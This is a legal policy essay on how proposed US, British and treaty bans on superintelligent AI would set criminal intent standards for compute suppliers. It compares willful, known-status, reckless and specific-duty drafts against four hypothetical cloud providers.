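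Reason, a libertarian magazine, says in its critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the maximum penalties as 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means dissolving them. Both penalties extend to attempts to violate or circumvent the bans. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the 20 years would apply in some cases.

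The sponsors compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One nuclear statute with the same maximum, section 832 of title 18, applies to people who "willfully" take part in a foreign terrorist power's weapons program or "knowingly" give it material support. If a reckless violation of the AI ban could also bring 20 years, a supplier who only suspected that a project was barred would face the same maximum sentence as someone who knowingly supported such a weapons program.

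It is unclear whether the bill covers cloud companies. According to Reason, it forbids developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics. Renting out processors is not obviously any of these, but a provider stores its customers' models on its own disks, and a prosecutor might call that possession. Free computing credits could count as funding. A provider that meant to help a customer break the ban could also be guilty of aiding and abetting.

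Recklessness would be especially hard to apply to these characteristics. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions. Another characteristic is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The magazine *Reason* notes that the sponsors said today's models can automate research, and concludes that the bill would already outlaw systems from the leading AI companies. If so, almost any data center manager who hosts such a model and reads the news is aware of a substantial risk that it is illegal. A list of named systems or developers would remove most of this difficulty.

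Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. According to Reason, Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI. Its drafters will also have to decide which mental state to require.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses suppliers more directly. Countries that joined could not assist prohibited research, including by "hosting" it or by providing controlled chips. The commentary gives the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three countries would have to prevent its part. The treaty would also put inspectors in large data centers and could require operators to declare what their chips are doing. If an operator lied in a declaration, the lie would be better evidence of its knowledge than is available in most sanctions cases.

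Under the draft, each country would create an agency to penalize restricted research, with penalties "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and strong enough to deter. The draft does not specify what mental state a violation requires, so a country could join with a law like IEEPA, one like the British sanctions regulations, or something different from both. A footnote suggests that countries might treat a researcher who "deliberately" seeks to build superintelligence as guilty of a crime against humanity, but that description would rarely fit a cloud company.

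Under the treaty, unauthorized AI development above the set limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This assumption avoids arguments about motive between governments, but it could cause trouble if a country copied it into its criminal law. In an American criminal trial it would probably be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors to presume a defendant's intent. Congress could avoid the problem by making the unauthorized training itself the crime, so that prosecutors would not have to prove its purpose.

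In Britain, the Labour member of Parliament Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would create new crimes punishable by large fines or imprisonment, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Such bills rarely become law without government support. If the bill's offenses followed British sanctions law, reasonable cause to suspect would be enough for a conviction.

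### Four draft offenses

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to supply a listed AI project with the power of more than 760 H100s at once. A strict civil penalty applies to every violation. For the crime, Congress could choose among four versions:

| Draft | A person commits a crime if he | Closest existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Willful | willfully makes a forbidden supply | IEEPA |
| Known status | makes a forbidden supply, knowing that the project is on the list | The ban on material support for terrorist groups |
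| Reckless | makes a forbidden supply of at least 10²⁵ operations, aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the project is on the list | The superintelligence bill, in part |
| Specific duty | makes a forbidden supply, knowing that this particular law forbids it | Criminal tax law |

The known-status draft should require only that the defendant knew the project was listed. Requiring knowledge that it was "barred" would come close to requiring knowledge of the law, since a barred project is one that others may not supply. Congress took a similar approach to material support for terrorism. A supplier must know that a group is a designated terrorist organization or engages in terrorism, but need not know that helping it is a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

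The drafts can be tested on four hypothetical providers. Each charges about $42 million to supply 2,400 H100s for a year to a customer that is on the list or is a front for a listed project.

The first provider's customer is a shell company with forged ownership papers and a staffed office. The provider runs every reasonable check and suspects nothing.

At the second provider, a sales manager who knows about the ban sees that the customer is a month-old company, that an unrelated firm pays its bills, and that its engineers use a listed developer's email addresses. He thinks the customer could well be a front and signs the contract without asking anyone.

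The third provider knows that its customer is listed. Its lawyers, who have all the facts, advise that the ban does not cover four leases of 600 chips each through separate subsidiaries. The executive in charge believes them, but a court later adds the leases together.

At the fourth company, a director tells an engineer to set up the machines. The engineer recognizes the customer's name from the list and asks whether the company may serve it. The director falsely tells her that the lawyers have approved, and she believes him.

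| Who is on trial | Willful | Known status | Reckless | Specific duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager deceived by the shell company | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Manager who ignored warning signs | Guilty only if willfully blind | Guilty only if willfully blind | Guilty | Guilty only if willfully blind |
| Executive who split the job on legal advice | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
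| Engineer who followed orders | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |

All four companies owe a civil penalty, with a maximum of about $84 million if Congress copies IEEPA's formula. The willful and specific-duty drafts give the same result every time, which suggests that the choice between them matters less than the courts' attention to it would imply.

The known-status draft has the oddest results. Under it, an executive who took legal advice and an engineer who asked the right question would be guilty, but the manager who suspected the truth and did not care would usually be acquitted. If the director had told the engineer that the company held a license, a court might protect her by requiring proof that she knew the supply was unauthorized, as the Supreme Court did for doctors in *Ruan*. A court would be less likely to excuse someone who simply misunderstood the law.

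Under the reckless draft, the manager would be guilty, but so would the executive and the engineer, because anyone who knows that a customer is listed is aware of the risk that it is listed. Congress could correct this by also requiring recklessness about the law, so that the defendant must be aware of a substantial risk both that the project is listed and that the supply is unlawful. The manager would still be guilty, but the engineer and the executive probably would not be, since each had asked and received an answer that seemed reliable. This version sorts the four cases better than any of the drafts in the table. It would work best as a lesser crime beneath the willful one, with a maximum sentence closer to the Clean Water Act's three years for knowing violations than to IEEPA's 20.

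Small changes in the facts can matter more than the choice of draft. If the executive had told his lawyers that the four leases were for unrelated customers, their advice would not protect him, and the lie would be strong evidence that he expected different advice if he told the truth. Prosecutors could probably also meet the specific-duty standard, because the lawyers' memo explained the limit to him. If the director had told the engineer to enter a false customer name in the records, she would have had trouble convincing a jury that she thought the lease was lawful.

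The director knew that the customer was listed and lied about the legal approval. If he also knew that the lease was forbidden, as the lie suggests, he is guilty under every draft, so Congress does not need a lower standard to convict the person most responsible. Congress should, however, change IEEPA's civil tier before copying it, because section 1705's civil penalty applies to "any person" and would let a regulator fine the engineer too. Strict liability makes sense for a company that earns $42 million from a lease and can pay for the checks. For employees, Congress could require proof of at least recklessness before they can be fined.
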